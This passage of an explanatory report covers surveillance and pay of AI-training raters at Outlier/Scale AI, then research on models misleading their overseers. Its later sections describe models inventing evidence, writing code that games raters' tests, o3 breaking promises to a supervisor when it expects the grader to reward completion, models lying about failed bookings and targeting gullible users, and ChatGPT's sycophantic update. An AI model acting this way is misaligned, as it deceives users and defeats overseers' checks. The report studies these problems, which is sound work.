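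Much of the technical evidence comes from DiPLab, a Paris research group that studies platform work. Its report also accuses Outlier of attracting people with false promises of flexible, well-paid work (Ciraolo, 2026, *Sfruttati e sorvegliati*). The researchers interviewed about 35 raters in 13 European countries, captured network traffic from the browsers of 11 of them and read 94 instruction manuals, according to an AI-written summary published by Hetzscholdt (2026, *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints*).

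Eleven browsers is a small sample, but the traffic captures are better evidence about trackers than 35 interviews are about pay, because a website usually sends much the same code to everyone, whereas raters' earnings vary with their country, skills and luck. The captures list the companies a browser contacted and sometimes what it sent, but they do not prove whether the rater had agreed to this or what the companies did with the data. Outlier's cookie policy describes a tool that lets users choose which trackers to accept. A regulator would need Scale AI's own records of those choices to establish whether raters had agreed to the tracking.

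Scale AI rejected the complaints on 28 October as "unfounded and inaccurate". It said that it discloses its practices and that they require raters' consent. It also said it doesn't sell raters' personal data or use it to train customers' models (Popular AI, 2026, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*). By early November, no regulator had found that the company had broken the law.

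### Consent and the other lawful grounds

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows companies to use personal data only on one of six lawful grounds. One is the person's consent. Four others cover data that a company needs to carry out a contract with the person, obey the law, protect someone's life or perform a public task. The last, legitimate interests, covers uses that serve the company's own purposes, as long as the person's rights do not outweigh them.

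Korff emphasizes in a submission to European regulators that consent must be freely given and specific. Raters who lose paid work by refusing are not very free to refuse. Under the GDPR, regulators judging whether consent was free must consider whether a company made a contract depend on agreement to data use that the contract didn't need. Valid consent at work is still possible. A rater would have a real choice about a face scan if she could prove her identity on a video call instead and get the same tasks. Scale AI's privacy policy mentions an alternative to face scans "under certain circumstances" but doesn't explain what those circumstances are.

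Scale AI mostly relies on legal grounds other than consent, although its public reply emphasized agreement. Its privacy policy cites legitimate interests as the ground for identity checks, and an August 2026 notice cites the same ground for a separate tool that records raters' screens on some projects. According to Popular AI's account of the notice, the company expressly does not rely on consent for screen monitoring. Raters start the tool themselves and may refuse it, but those who refuse can do paid work only on projects that don't require it, if any are in the queue.

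Scale AI's two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because a person can agree to something in the everyday sense without giving the consent the GDPR requires. But this distinction weakens the company's reply as a defence. If Scale AI relies on legitimate interests as its legal ground, it has to show that the monitoring is justified, and it can't do so just by pointing out that raters clicked "accept".

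The GDPR also prohibits companies from using biometric data, such as face scans, to identify people unless a special exception applies, and legitimate interests is not one of the exceptions. Explicit consent is, but it must be freely given. Scale AI may obtain explicit consent during the scan, in which case the dispute will be about whether raters had a real alternative. Advertising trackers fall under separate European rules, which require consent before a website stores or reads information on someone's device, unless this is strictly necessary for the service the person asked for. Telling TikTok about a rater's visit does not seem strictly necessary for ranking answers.

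### Whether the monitoring is necessary

The case for some monitoring is fairly strong. Developers buy preference data to learn what people think, but if raters paste in a chatbot's opinions, the reward model learns the chatbot's preferences instead. Someone without medical training may also buy a doctor's account and judge medical answers, which could eventually harm patients who trust the finished system. Fraud also takes tasks from honest raters, whose queue is often empty. Scale AI says its checks prevent fraud, protect customers' confidential material and ensure accurate pay.

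In its guidelines on web scraping, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026), which coordinates European data protection regulators, sets out three conditions a company must meet to rely on legitimate interests. The interest must be legitimate, the data use must be necessary for it, and the person's rights must not take precedence over it. Preventing fraud easily meets the first condition. The second is harder for Scale AI to meet, because less intrusive checks might prevent much of the same fraud.

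| Problem | Less intrusive check | Who could still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Selling or lending accounts | An identity check at sign-up, repeated if the device, country or bank account changes | A relative using the same computer |
| Pasting in AI answers | Detecting pasted text in the answer box, and asking raters to explain some choices | Someone who retypes an answer from a phone |
| Leaking confidential material | Recording only the task window, and marking each rater's copy of the text | Someone who photographs the screen and rewords the text |
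| Claiming pay for idle time | Recording when the rater opens a task, acts on it and submits it | Someone who works slowly on purpose |

These checks are imperfect, but a recording of the whole screen would not reveal a phone beside the keyboard either. It can catch less careful cheats, such as a rater with a chatbot open in the next tab. Vendors can also plant questions with known answers, or compare each rater's choices with those of others. These methods work well for factual tasks but badly for matters of taste. Comparing raters could penalize those who honestly prefer the less popular answer, and their disagreement is part of what the developer is paying to learn.

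Screen recording can harm honest raters. The tool captures the screen about once a minute, and the captures can include private messages and other tabs. Scale AI says it deletes ordinary captures after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and that it may keep video for 90 days. Automated systems scan for violations, and in severe cases a single capture can lead to a suspension or loss of pay.

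With so many captures, even a very accurate detector will make mistakes. A rater who worked 29 monitored hours a week would produce 1,740 captures in that time, or about 90,000 a year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the detector wrongly flagged one honest capture in 100,000 and that its errors were independent. The rater would then have about a 60% chance of being falsely flagged at least once within a year. This is why it matters whether a person reviews each flag before the company withholds pay.

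Screen recording on a project with secret material may therefore be defensible, if the company limits it to the task and a human checks the flags. Repeated face scans are harder to defend unless something suspicious prompts them. Preventing fraud does not justify advertising trackers. Scale AI shares data with advertising networks for marketing, according to its privacy policy, and it could advertise for new raters without tracking existing ones.

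### Pay and employment status

Outlier classes its raters as independent contractors. In the United States, contractors generally have no right to a minimum wage or overtime pay, so the unpaid training and the discounted overtime may be lawful if the classification is right. That classification is hard to defend in California, where a company must usually show that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business and has an independent trade. The second condition looks particularly difficult for Scale AI to meet, since producing training data is its business.

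Steve McKinney, a former Outlier rater, sued Scale AI in San Francisco in December 2024, alleging wage theft and misclassification. According to AlgorithmWatch, he claims the company promised him $25 an hour and paid only part of it. A rater in San Diego brought a similar case the next month about overtime and rest periods. A suit from October 2024 accuses Scale AI, Outlier and the staffing company HireArt of dismissing more than 500 workers without the legally required 60 days' notice. In other cases, raters say they had to discuss suicide and murder with chatbots without adequate safeguards. Scale AI told AFP that it warns raters about such topics, lets them stop a task at any time, and offers mental-health resources.

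Litigation against Scale AI was ongoing in October 2025, and the company declined to comment on it. The US Department of Labor had also investigated the company's pay practices but dropped the inquiry in May 2025. The Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* reports that lawyers have brought cases against several comparable vendors too. In an earlier case, workers sued CrowdFlower, a vendor that distributed small online tasks, for paying them less than the minimum wage. The company settled for about $585,000 in the mid-2010s, without a ruling on whether such workers are employees.

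*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the Communications Workers of America's Alphabet branch with the advocacy group TechEquity, has the best figures on the wider American workforce. The researchers surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 in depth. The median wage was $15 an hour and the median week had 29 paid hours, which would come to $22,620 a year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and 23% had health insurance from their employer.

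Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid when there were no tasks. For someone with the median wage and hours, eight unpaid hours of waiting a week would reduce real pay from $15 to $11.76 an hour, close to what John earned after his unpaid training. The survey also contains bad news for developers. About 87% said they regularly got tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for, and more than half of those with a time target felt it was often too short for accurate work.

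These percentages are rough. Even with a random sample of 160, the share on public assistance could easily be seven points higher or lower, and unhappy workers may have been more willing to answer a union's survey. The respondents also did many kinds of data work, including rating Google's search results, so the figures are not specific to Outlier.

Outlier has advertised $30 to $50 an hour for experts in biology, Malay or computer programming in Spanish, far more than the $1.32 to $2 an hour that OpenAI's labellers took home in Kenya. Across Outlier and rivals such as Mercor and Surge, specialists can earn $150 an hour or more, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). These specialists include programmers, lawyers, bankers and journalists, some of them between jobs.

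Specialists are drawn to the work partly by the money and partly by the freedom to work from anywhere, at hours that fit around another job or a family. One woman described the difficulties of platform work to the researcher Mira Wallis, but added that she knew she was free. Lower-paid raters often value the same freedom, particularly single parents and people caring for elderly relatives. An account of exploitation should take this seriously, because a conventional job with fixed hours might be worse for them. But specialists can lose their income as suddenly as other raters when tasks run out. A company could also end unpaid training and unexplained suspensions while still offering flexible hours.

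### New rules for platform work

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, addresses several of these problems. It covers online work as well as deliveries and taxi rides, and applies to work done in the EU wherever the platform has its headquarters. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone, the law must presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Outlier's timers and monitoring suggest control, but raters have the right to ignore any task, which is evidence against it, so the outcome may differ between countries.

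Other protections in the directive also cover genuine freelancers. Platforms must tell people which automated systems monitor them and affect their work. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the platform must give written reasons. The rater can then ask the platform to review the decision. Platforms may not use automated systems to process private conversations or to collect data when people are neither working nor offering to work. Screenshots of a rater's whole screen could easily break the rule on conversations. The directive forbids searching a database of faces to identify someone, but still allows a platform to scan a rater's face and compare it with facial data she provided earlier, if the GDPR permits it.

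Platforms must also give people a private way to contact each other. This could matter a lot on Outlier, where raters rarely meet and confidentiality agreements discourage them from discussing their work.

None of this helps the rater in India. In 2026 the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour, adopted standards on platform work that have a wider reach. Delegates had decided a year earlier that these should be a binding convention and a non-binding recommendation. The draft covered platform workers whether or not they were employees, and dealt with pay, social security, personal data, automated decisions and the suspension of accounts. But a convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and governments that compete for outsourced work may be slow to ratify.

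## An experiment in which training made a model better at misleading its raters

Better pay and less monitoring would not stop an AI system from misleading the people who rate it. Researchers had long suspected that training on human approval would produce convincing mistakes, but in most early demonstrations they built in the bad behaviour themselves, for example by instructing a model to deceive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first systematic test of whether such behaviour arises under ordinary training. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people accepted far more of the wrong answers. A later critique disputes how ordinary the training was.

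### Being right and looking right

The experiment involves three rewards. True correctness is whether an answer is right, which careful people can establish without a time limit. The human rating is the verdict of a rater with limited time. The proxy is an automatic score, usually from a reward model, that approximates the rater's verdict, and training directly raises it. Developers want correctness, but checking it at scale costs too much, so they train on the proxy and hope that right answers score highest.

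That hope can fail even if raters do prefer right answers. Suppose raters approve 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and a model gets 50 of 100 questions right. It receives 60 approvals. Correcting ten of its mistakes would add four more. If it corrected none but argued for its wrong answers well enough that raters approved 65% of them, it would gain 12 or 13. The model would have to correct about 31 of its 50 mistakes to gain as many approvals through accuracy. On hard questions, making wrong answers more convincing may well be easier than correcting that many.

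The model trains against the proxy rather than the raters, so the experiment had to test whether tricks learned on the proxy would also work on people. Tricks that earn a high score from a reward model often look absurd to a person, who can then reject the answer.

### The experiment and its results

Wen and colleagues used two small models, each with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote Python programs to solve algorithm puzzles.

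They trained the reading model in two separate runs, one with a task-specific reward model fitted to people's verdicts on arguments of the same kind, and the other with a general reward model fitted to visitors' votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed its two easiest tests. They chose this stand-in after a pilot in which raters wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The stand-in's correlation with human ratings was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between different people's ratings.

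The researchers then hired 35 people through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and gave them three minutes to judge each reading answer with the passage in front of them. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. Each task had 250 questions. No rater saw the same question twice or knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

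| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The correctness of the model's answers barely changed in any of the three runs. With the task-specific reward model, raters accepted 41 of every 100 wrong answers before training and 65 afterwards. Their overall error rate was 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

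The reading raters used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain the decline. Between 71% and 90% of individual raters got worse, depending on the run, so a few gullible people didn't cause it either. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the decline.

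### How the outputs misled people

The reading model made up evidence both before and after training, but its inventions were more convincing afterwards. In one example, it supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with invented quotations, including named economists and figures for the gain to the British economy. The rater wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which raters noticed easily. After training, its arguments were consistent, and it made subtler errors about cause and effect.

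Raters could in principle have checked these arguments against the passage, but in three minutes they could read only roughly a fifth of it. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace.

The programming model's faulty programs often passed all three to five tests that a rater wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the earlier model's passed 58.3%, but the rater accepted only the trained model's program. The trained model also wrote more tangled code, with fewer of the small named functions that help a reader find a mistake. Raters gave up on following the logic and relied on their own tests, which the programs were good at passing.

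Automatic detection did not help either. One detector had identified planted faults in another model almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on these outputs. Methods that catch deception planted by researchers may therefore miss deception that arises unintentionally from training.

### Whether the training was ordinary

The models were small and dated, the time limits were tight, and the programming reward was a stand-in. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) make a more damaging criticism, having inspected the code while trying to build on the work. During training, the code cut each story to roughly its first tenth. They estimate that 86 to 88% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the story, so it could judge only whether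 an argument sounded good. A model trained this way can't learn to be right and can raise its score only by becoming more persuasive.

Chandna and colleagues reran the reading experiment with the general reward model. With the original settings, reward again rose without a rise in accuracy, and the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. They then supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

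This seriously weakens the finding but does not completely refute it. The team repaired only one of the three runs and hired no human raters, so nobody knows whether people would find the repaired model's remaining mistakes, 28 in every 100, easier or harder to catch. Which repair mattered is also unclear. When the team reintroduced the cuts but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. In the programming run, the team found that the code had cut about 35% of the prompts and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. They did not retrain that model.

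In reply, the original researchers said that the flaws in the reward were part of the design, because real raters cannot check a long document in a few minutes either. They had not told the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. They also said that many companies with less computing power than the leading developers cut their texts too. Chandna and colleagues answer that these choices look more like bugs because the paper never mentions them.

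The critics are more convincing on whether the training was "ordinary", since a competent developer would not train a model to answer questions about text it hasn't seen. The reply has some force for tasks that are too hard for the rater, the reward model and perhaps the system itself, because these resemble the experiment even when nobody has made a mistake. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that people accept the errors such training produces, but much weaker evidence of how often normal training produces them. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that commercial systems trained on user feedback have already misled people.

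### Evidence from stronger models

Later work at Google DeepMind found the same gap between correct and convincing solutions in a much more capable model, without the problem of missing text. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained the model to solve mathematics problems, using the approval of a weaker AI judge as the reward. The judge saw each question and solution in full. As training continued, its approval rose while the share of correct solutions fell, and it became worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Because the judge was an AI, the result doesn't show that the same solutions would have misled people.

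Researchers at OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research investigated whether a model's beliefs about what its grader wants affect its behaviour. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model can score well, or even exploit a flaw in the reward, without doing this. Behaviour alone usually won't reveal the difference, because a model trying to please the grader and one trying to do what its developers intended act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

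To separate the two, the team changed the models' beliefs by training them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. They started with versions of OpenAI's o3 from several points in a training run without safety training, and made copies of each. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

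The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. In one transcript, which the researchers chose for its clarity, the late version recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would only run tests, then made the promise and broke it.

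These results come from one training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the added documents may have changed the models in other ways. The grader was automated, so no human rater was deceived. But the experiment is relevant to whether models intend to mislead, which was hard to establish in the small models of 2024. By the end of the run, o3's honesty depended heavily on whether it expected honesty to be rewarded.

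### Manipulation that nobody intended

Wen and colleagues stress that no developer wanted the models to fool anyone, and this is the main argument against calling the result manipulation. A bee orchid attracts male bees by resembling a female, but nobody accuses the orchid of wrongdoing. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on scores probably has no more conception of a rater than the orchid has of a bee. Even Marcia Baron's weaker condition, that a manipulator need only be reckless, requires someone with an aim. On this view, the raters simply encountered persuasive errors, and calling this manipulation wrongly attributes a mind to the software.

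On the other side, training kept the arguments that scored well on a prediction of human approval, so their expected effect on people is part of the reason the model produces them. A misprint in a book, by contrast, has no tendency to be convincing. The influence was also hidden from raters, as Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition of manipulation requires. Developers may not notice it either, because they usually check a model by reading some of its outputs, and a convincing error can fool them too.

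Michael Klenk's test of indifference fits the case best, because a reward for approval does not distinguish good reasons from fake ones. *The Polite Liar* (2025) similarly argues that raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty, so training favours confident assertion whether or not the model has grounds for it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a study of disregard for truth in language models, found that after RLHF more than 80% of a model's responses got the top rating, and all four kinds of misleading language it tracked became more common in a test about selling products. On political questions, weasel words rose by almost 10%, and other kinds by less.

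Klenk's test also shows where the comparison with the orchid fails. Nobody chose the orchid's shape, but developers choose the reward, the time limit and the rate of pay, and they have had published warnings since at least 2024. Such outputs therefore seem to manipulate raters, and the developers seem answerable for it through negligence rather than deceit. This judgement changes little if the cause was a bug, because training a model to discuss text it can't see is also careless. The o3 results may eventually require a harsher description of the models themselves, because a system that recalls what its developers want, works out what the grader will check and then breaks a promise has at least something resembling an aim.

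### What it does to the rater

In the reading experiment, a rater earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. As her error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, her average pay per answer would have fallen from about $2.36 to $2.12, or 10% less for the same effort. Most raters are not paid by accuracy, but one who honestly falls for a convincing error may fail a vendor's planted questions, and on some platforms she could lose future tasks as a result.

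The less visible wrong is that the rater's work can defeat its own purpose. She agreed to help make a system more accurate, but each time one of its answers fools her, her approval trains it to give more answers like that. Working harder doesn't reliably protect her, as the programming students found. Spotting bluffs may be part of her job, as it is for a teacher who marks essays, but the teacher knows that students bluff and isn't unknowingly training them to bluff better. Raters deserve at least the same knowledge. It wouldn't make them accurate, but it would let them make an informed choice about taking part, and perhaps ask for more time.

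### Helping raters judge

Giving raters more time should fix the problem for the reading task, since the correct answers in the experiment came from people who had no time limit. But at the same hourly wage, fifteen minutes per answer would cost five times as much as three. Time to do research can also backfire. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found that people became more confident in an AI system's answers after looking things up online, even when the answers were wrong. In a separate study of theirs with 192 participants, showing people arguments for both possible answers helped when the system was wrong but brought no overall gain.

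Another common safeguard is to ask several raters and take the majority verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked factual claims written by Google's Gemini, and majority voting raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. But voting helps only if raters are right more often than wrong. If three raters judge independently and each errs 42.9% of the time, their majority errs about 39% of the time. If each errs 58.5% of the time, as after training in the reading experiment, their majority errs about 63% of the time, so voting would give the misleading answers more support.

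Raters can also get help from AI in the form of evidence, advice or a debate in which two systems argue opposite sides. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested advice and debate on little-known scientific topics, with 507 human judgements. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with the wrong general belief. The table gives these judges' accuracy before and after the help, for the whole group. Jain and colleagues compared separate groups of raters on 280 claims for which their AI checker had low confidence.

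| Help given | Study | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results and quoted evidence | Jain and colleagues | 69.3% | 73.3% |
| One AI adviser arguing for one answer | Carro and colleagues | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate between two AI systems | Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a weighted vote among judges | Carro and colleagues | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The single adviser, which most resembles ordinary rating, did not help. Jain and colleagues found something similar when they showed raters the AI checker's verdict with its reasoning or its confidence. Raters did better when the checker was right and worse when it was wrong, despite warnings that it could be mistaken. Evidence without a verdict helped when the checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. CriticGPT, an AI that writes critiques, outperformed individual people, but people working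 with it did no better than it did alone.

Debate produced the larger gains, but judges who had read a debate were still wrong 42% of the time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that human judges reached 70.1% accuracy with debate on disputed claims about COVID-19. Debate did not help in Jain and colleagues' version, which showed the checker arguing for both verdicts.

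Debaters can also exploit the judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories. In most of the debates, one side had been rewritten with extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or a misleading first impression. The rewriting moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side accused the real culprit. The true effect could be from about 3 to 14 points. The researchers had kept only rewritings that swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical debate may be less vulnerable, although training would also select whatever sways the judge.

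When Kenton and colleagues added a critic to their mathematics training, the critic at first won almost every case by writing at great length, so they had to limit it to 150 words. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and did not collapse as training continued. Such methods may also become less effective over time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests in which every oversight method, including debate, succeeded less often as the system being overseen grew stronger.

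Raters also improved with experience. Between the first and last rounds of Jain and colleagues' study, the accuracy of unaided raters from the same pool rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. By the last round, the evidence display no longer helped, and showing raters the checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Developers who want raters who are hard to fool therefore have a practical reason to offer them steady work, since raters get little practice when their task queues are empty or they are suspended without explanation.

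## Training on users' approval: simulated users and the ChatGPT update of April 2025

A developer that wants more judgements than it can afford to buy can collect free thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its own users. Unlike hired raters, users ask about their own lives, so they may reward an answer for how it makes them feel. The system also often has information about users, from what they have just written or from a stored profile, while it usually has none about a hired rater.

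*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a developer trains a model directly on users' approval. Its models are small and old, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest as a demonstration of the incentive to manipulate users. The April 2025 update to ChatGPT showed a milder form of the same problem in a product that 500 million people used each week.

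### The experiment with simulated users

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their tests. All the users were simulated. In most settings, a second copy of the same model played the user, with instructions to take the user's point of view and rate each reply from 1 to 10.

In each round of training, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as if the user had pressed thumbs-up, and the worst-rated sixteenth as if the user had pressed thumbs-down. They trained the model to produce more replies like those in the first group and fewer like those in the second, then collected new conversations for the next round. Their method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, suits user feedback because it needs only approval or disapproval of single replies, not comparisons between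 replies.

They used about 128,000 opening messages in four everyday settings:

- **Therapy.** The user describes a problem such as drinking, gambling or violent urges, and wants encouragement to give in to it.
- **Booking.** The user asks for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event ticket. The booking tool always fails, but the user can't see this.
- **Advice.** The user is unsure whether to try something risky for the first time, such as smoking. If she goes ahead she enjoys it, and her later ratings rise.
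- **Politics.** The user asks a question that reveals a political leaning.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model told users that failed bookings had gone through, or tried to put them off the trip, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. It left drawbacks out of its advice and agreed with extreme political views. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets was considering selling medication taken from work. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to keep an eye on the inventory so nobody would notice. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful.

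### How the model came to target 2% of users

In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. That is a reasonable assumption for the bookings, where the error is hidden from users, but not for therapy, where many people would give a low rating to a chatbot that encouraged their gambling. The researchers therefore ran the therapy setting again with two kinds of user. Those whose profiles presented them as independent rated harmful encouragement poorly, while those whose profiles implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot rated it highly.

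Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful habits, while still giving everyone else sound advice.

The other 98% didn't prevent this because a model that can tell the two groups apart learns from independent users' ratings only how to treat independent users. Suppose that gullible users rate a sound reply 5 and a harmful one 9, while independent users rate them 7 and 2. If a model couldn't tell the groups apart and was harmful to everyone, its average rating would fall by about 4.8 points. A model that can tell them apart can be harmful only to gullible users, which raises its rating from each of them by 4 points and leaves its ratings from the rest unchanged.

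The model can use almost any cue to identify gullible users. In a follow-up experiment with equal numbers of gullible and other users, the profiles differed only in whether the person liked red or blue, and the model learned to target the people who liked red. In another, the opening messages were identical, so the model could identify gullible users only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gullible users and in 20% of conversations with the others, apparently because it had misjudged them.

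Hired raters are mostly safe from this kind of targeting, because a model with no information about its rater can learn only tricks that work on raters in general, like the convincing errors that Wen and colleagues found. Raters who chat with the model at length, as Anthropic's did, are more exposed because they reveal information about themselves.

### Why average scores and spot checks miss it

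A hypothetical chatbot holds a million conversations a day, 5% of them about personal problems. If 2% of those 50,000 conversations are with vulnerable users, and the chatbot encourages harm in 90% of these, it does so in 900 conversations a day, or 0.09% of the total. If a harmful conversation scores 10 and any other scores 0, the average score is 0.009, which rounds to zero at one decimal place. A reviewer who reads 500 conversations picked at random has a 64% chance of seeing none of the 900. If she reads 100 conversations about personal problems, she can expect to find about two harmful ones, which she may well attribute to chance.

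Standard tests can be even less useful than reading conversations at random. If none of the test questions contains the cue, the model will behave well on all of them, however many the developer runs. Williams and colleagues tested their trained models on public tests of sycophancy and toxic language. Scores often barely changed, and the model trained with 2% gullible users scored the same as the original model. The researchers advise developers to inspect conversations from training, which outside evaluators normally can't do.

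### Filtering and added safety training

One of the two remedies the researchers tried was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round. Even when these made up three quarters of the training data, they did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting. But they improved the model's scores on the public tests, which is arguably worse than having no effect, because a developer would have concluded that the remedy was working.

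The other remedy was to use GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to remove from the training data any conversations it classified as harmful. The team tried several versions, including one with written principles and one that trained the model against the removed conversations. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter missed this even though the team had noted in its instructions that users couldn't see the errors. In the therapy setting, the filter removed most of the blatant cases, but the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

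A stronger filter would presumably catch more. But with any filter, the model is still rewarded for whatever the filter misses, so training tends to move the model towards those cases.

### What simulated users can't establish

The main weakness of the experiment is that the researchers wrote the vulnerability into the simulated users and assumed the 2% figure. The results show that a model can learn to find such people through training, but they don't show how many exist or how often they reward harmful replies. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the settings were also contrived, since real booking tools usually work and trying gambling for the first time doesn't always go well.

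They reply that only a small minority needs to behave like this for the result to matter. This seems right for a very widely used product, since 2% of 500 million people is 10 million. A trial with real users would have been more convincing, but it could have harmed them, because it would have meant training a chatbot to encourage actual addicts.

The researchers also had a trained therapy model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user's wellbeing, and only rarely stated a harmful motive. This reasoning may not reflect how the model produces its answers, so it is weak evidence about whether the model had anything like an intention to exploit people.

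### The ChatGPT update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), the chatbot began to praise almost any idea a user put forward, however impractical or harmful. OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The longer one reports that, besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

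GPT-4o's training combined several reward signals for such things as whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked it. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

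A made-up example shows how this can happen without anyone rewarding flattery on purpose. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on users' approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the primary signal counts for 80% of the total and users' approval for the rest, the frank answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If the primary signal's weight drops to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8 with the same scores.

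#### Why OpenAI released it

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, including its tests of behaviour, and the small share of real users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who judged the model by chatting with it, said that it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had research under way on related problems, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy.

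OpenAI had good test results, but a few people were uneasy about the update. It released the update anyway, mainly because the trial users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The user trial was a poor check on this update because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had just been used in training. A model that had learned to win approval was bound to do well on it.

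By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

The correction came within four days, which was quick and perhaps lucky. The flattery was obvious and reached nearly everyone, so people complained. If the update had flattered only the users most likely to enjoy it, as the model did in the 2024 experiment, far fewer people would have complained, and there would have been no reason to expect such a quick correction.

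#### What OpenAI promised

In its first account, OpenAI blamed an excessive focus on short-term feedback. It said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily, train the model more directly against sycophancy, let users choose among several default personalities, and look for ways to use broader, "democratic" feedback to shape ChatGPT's behaviour.

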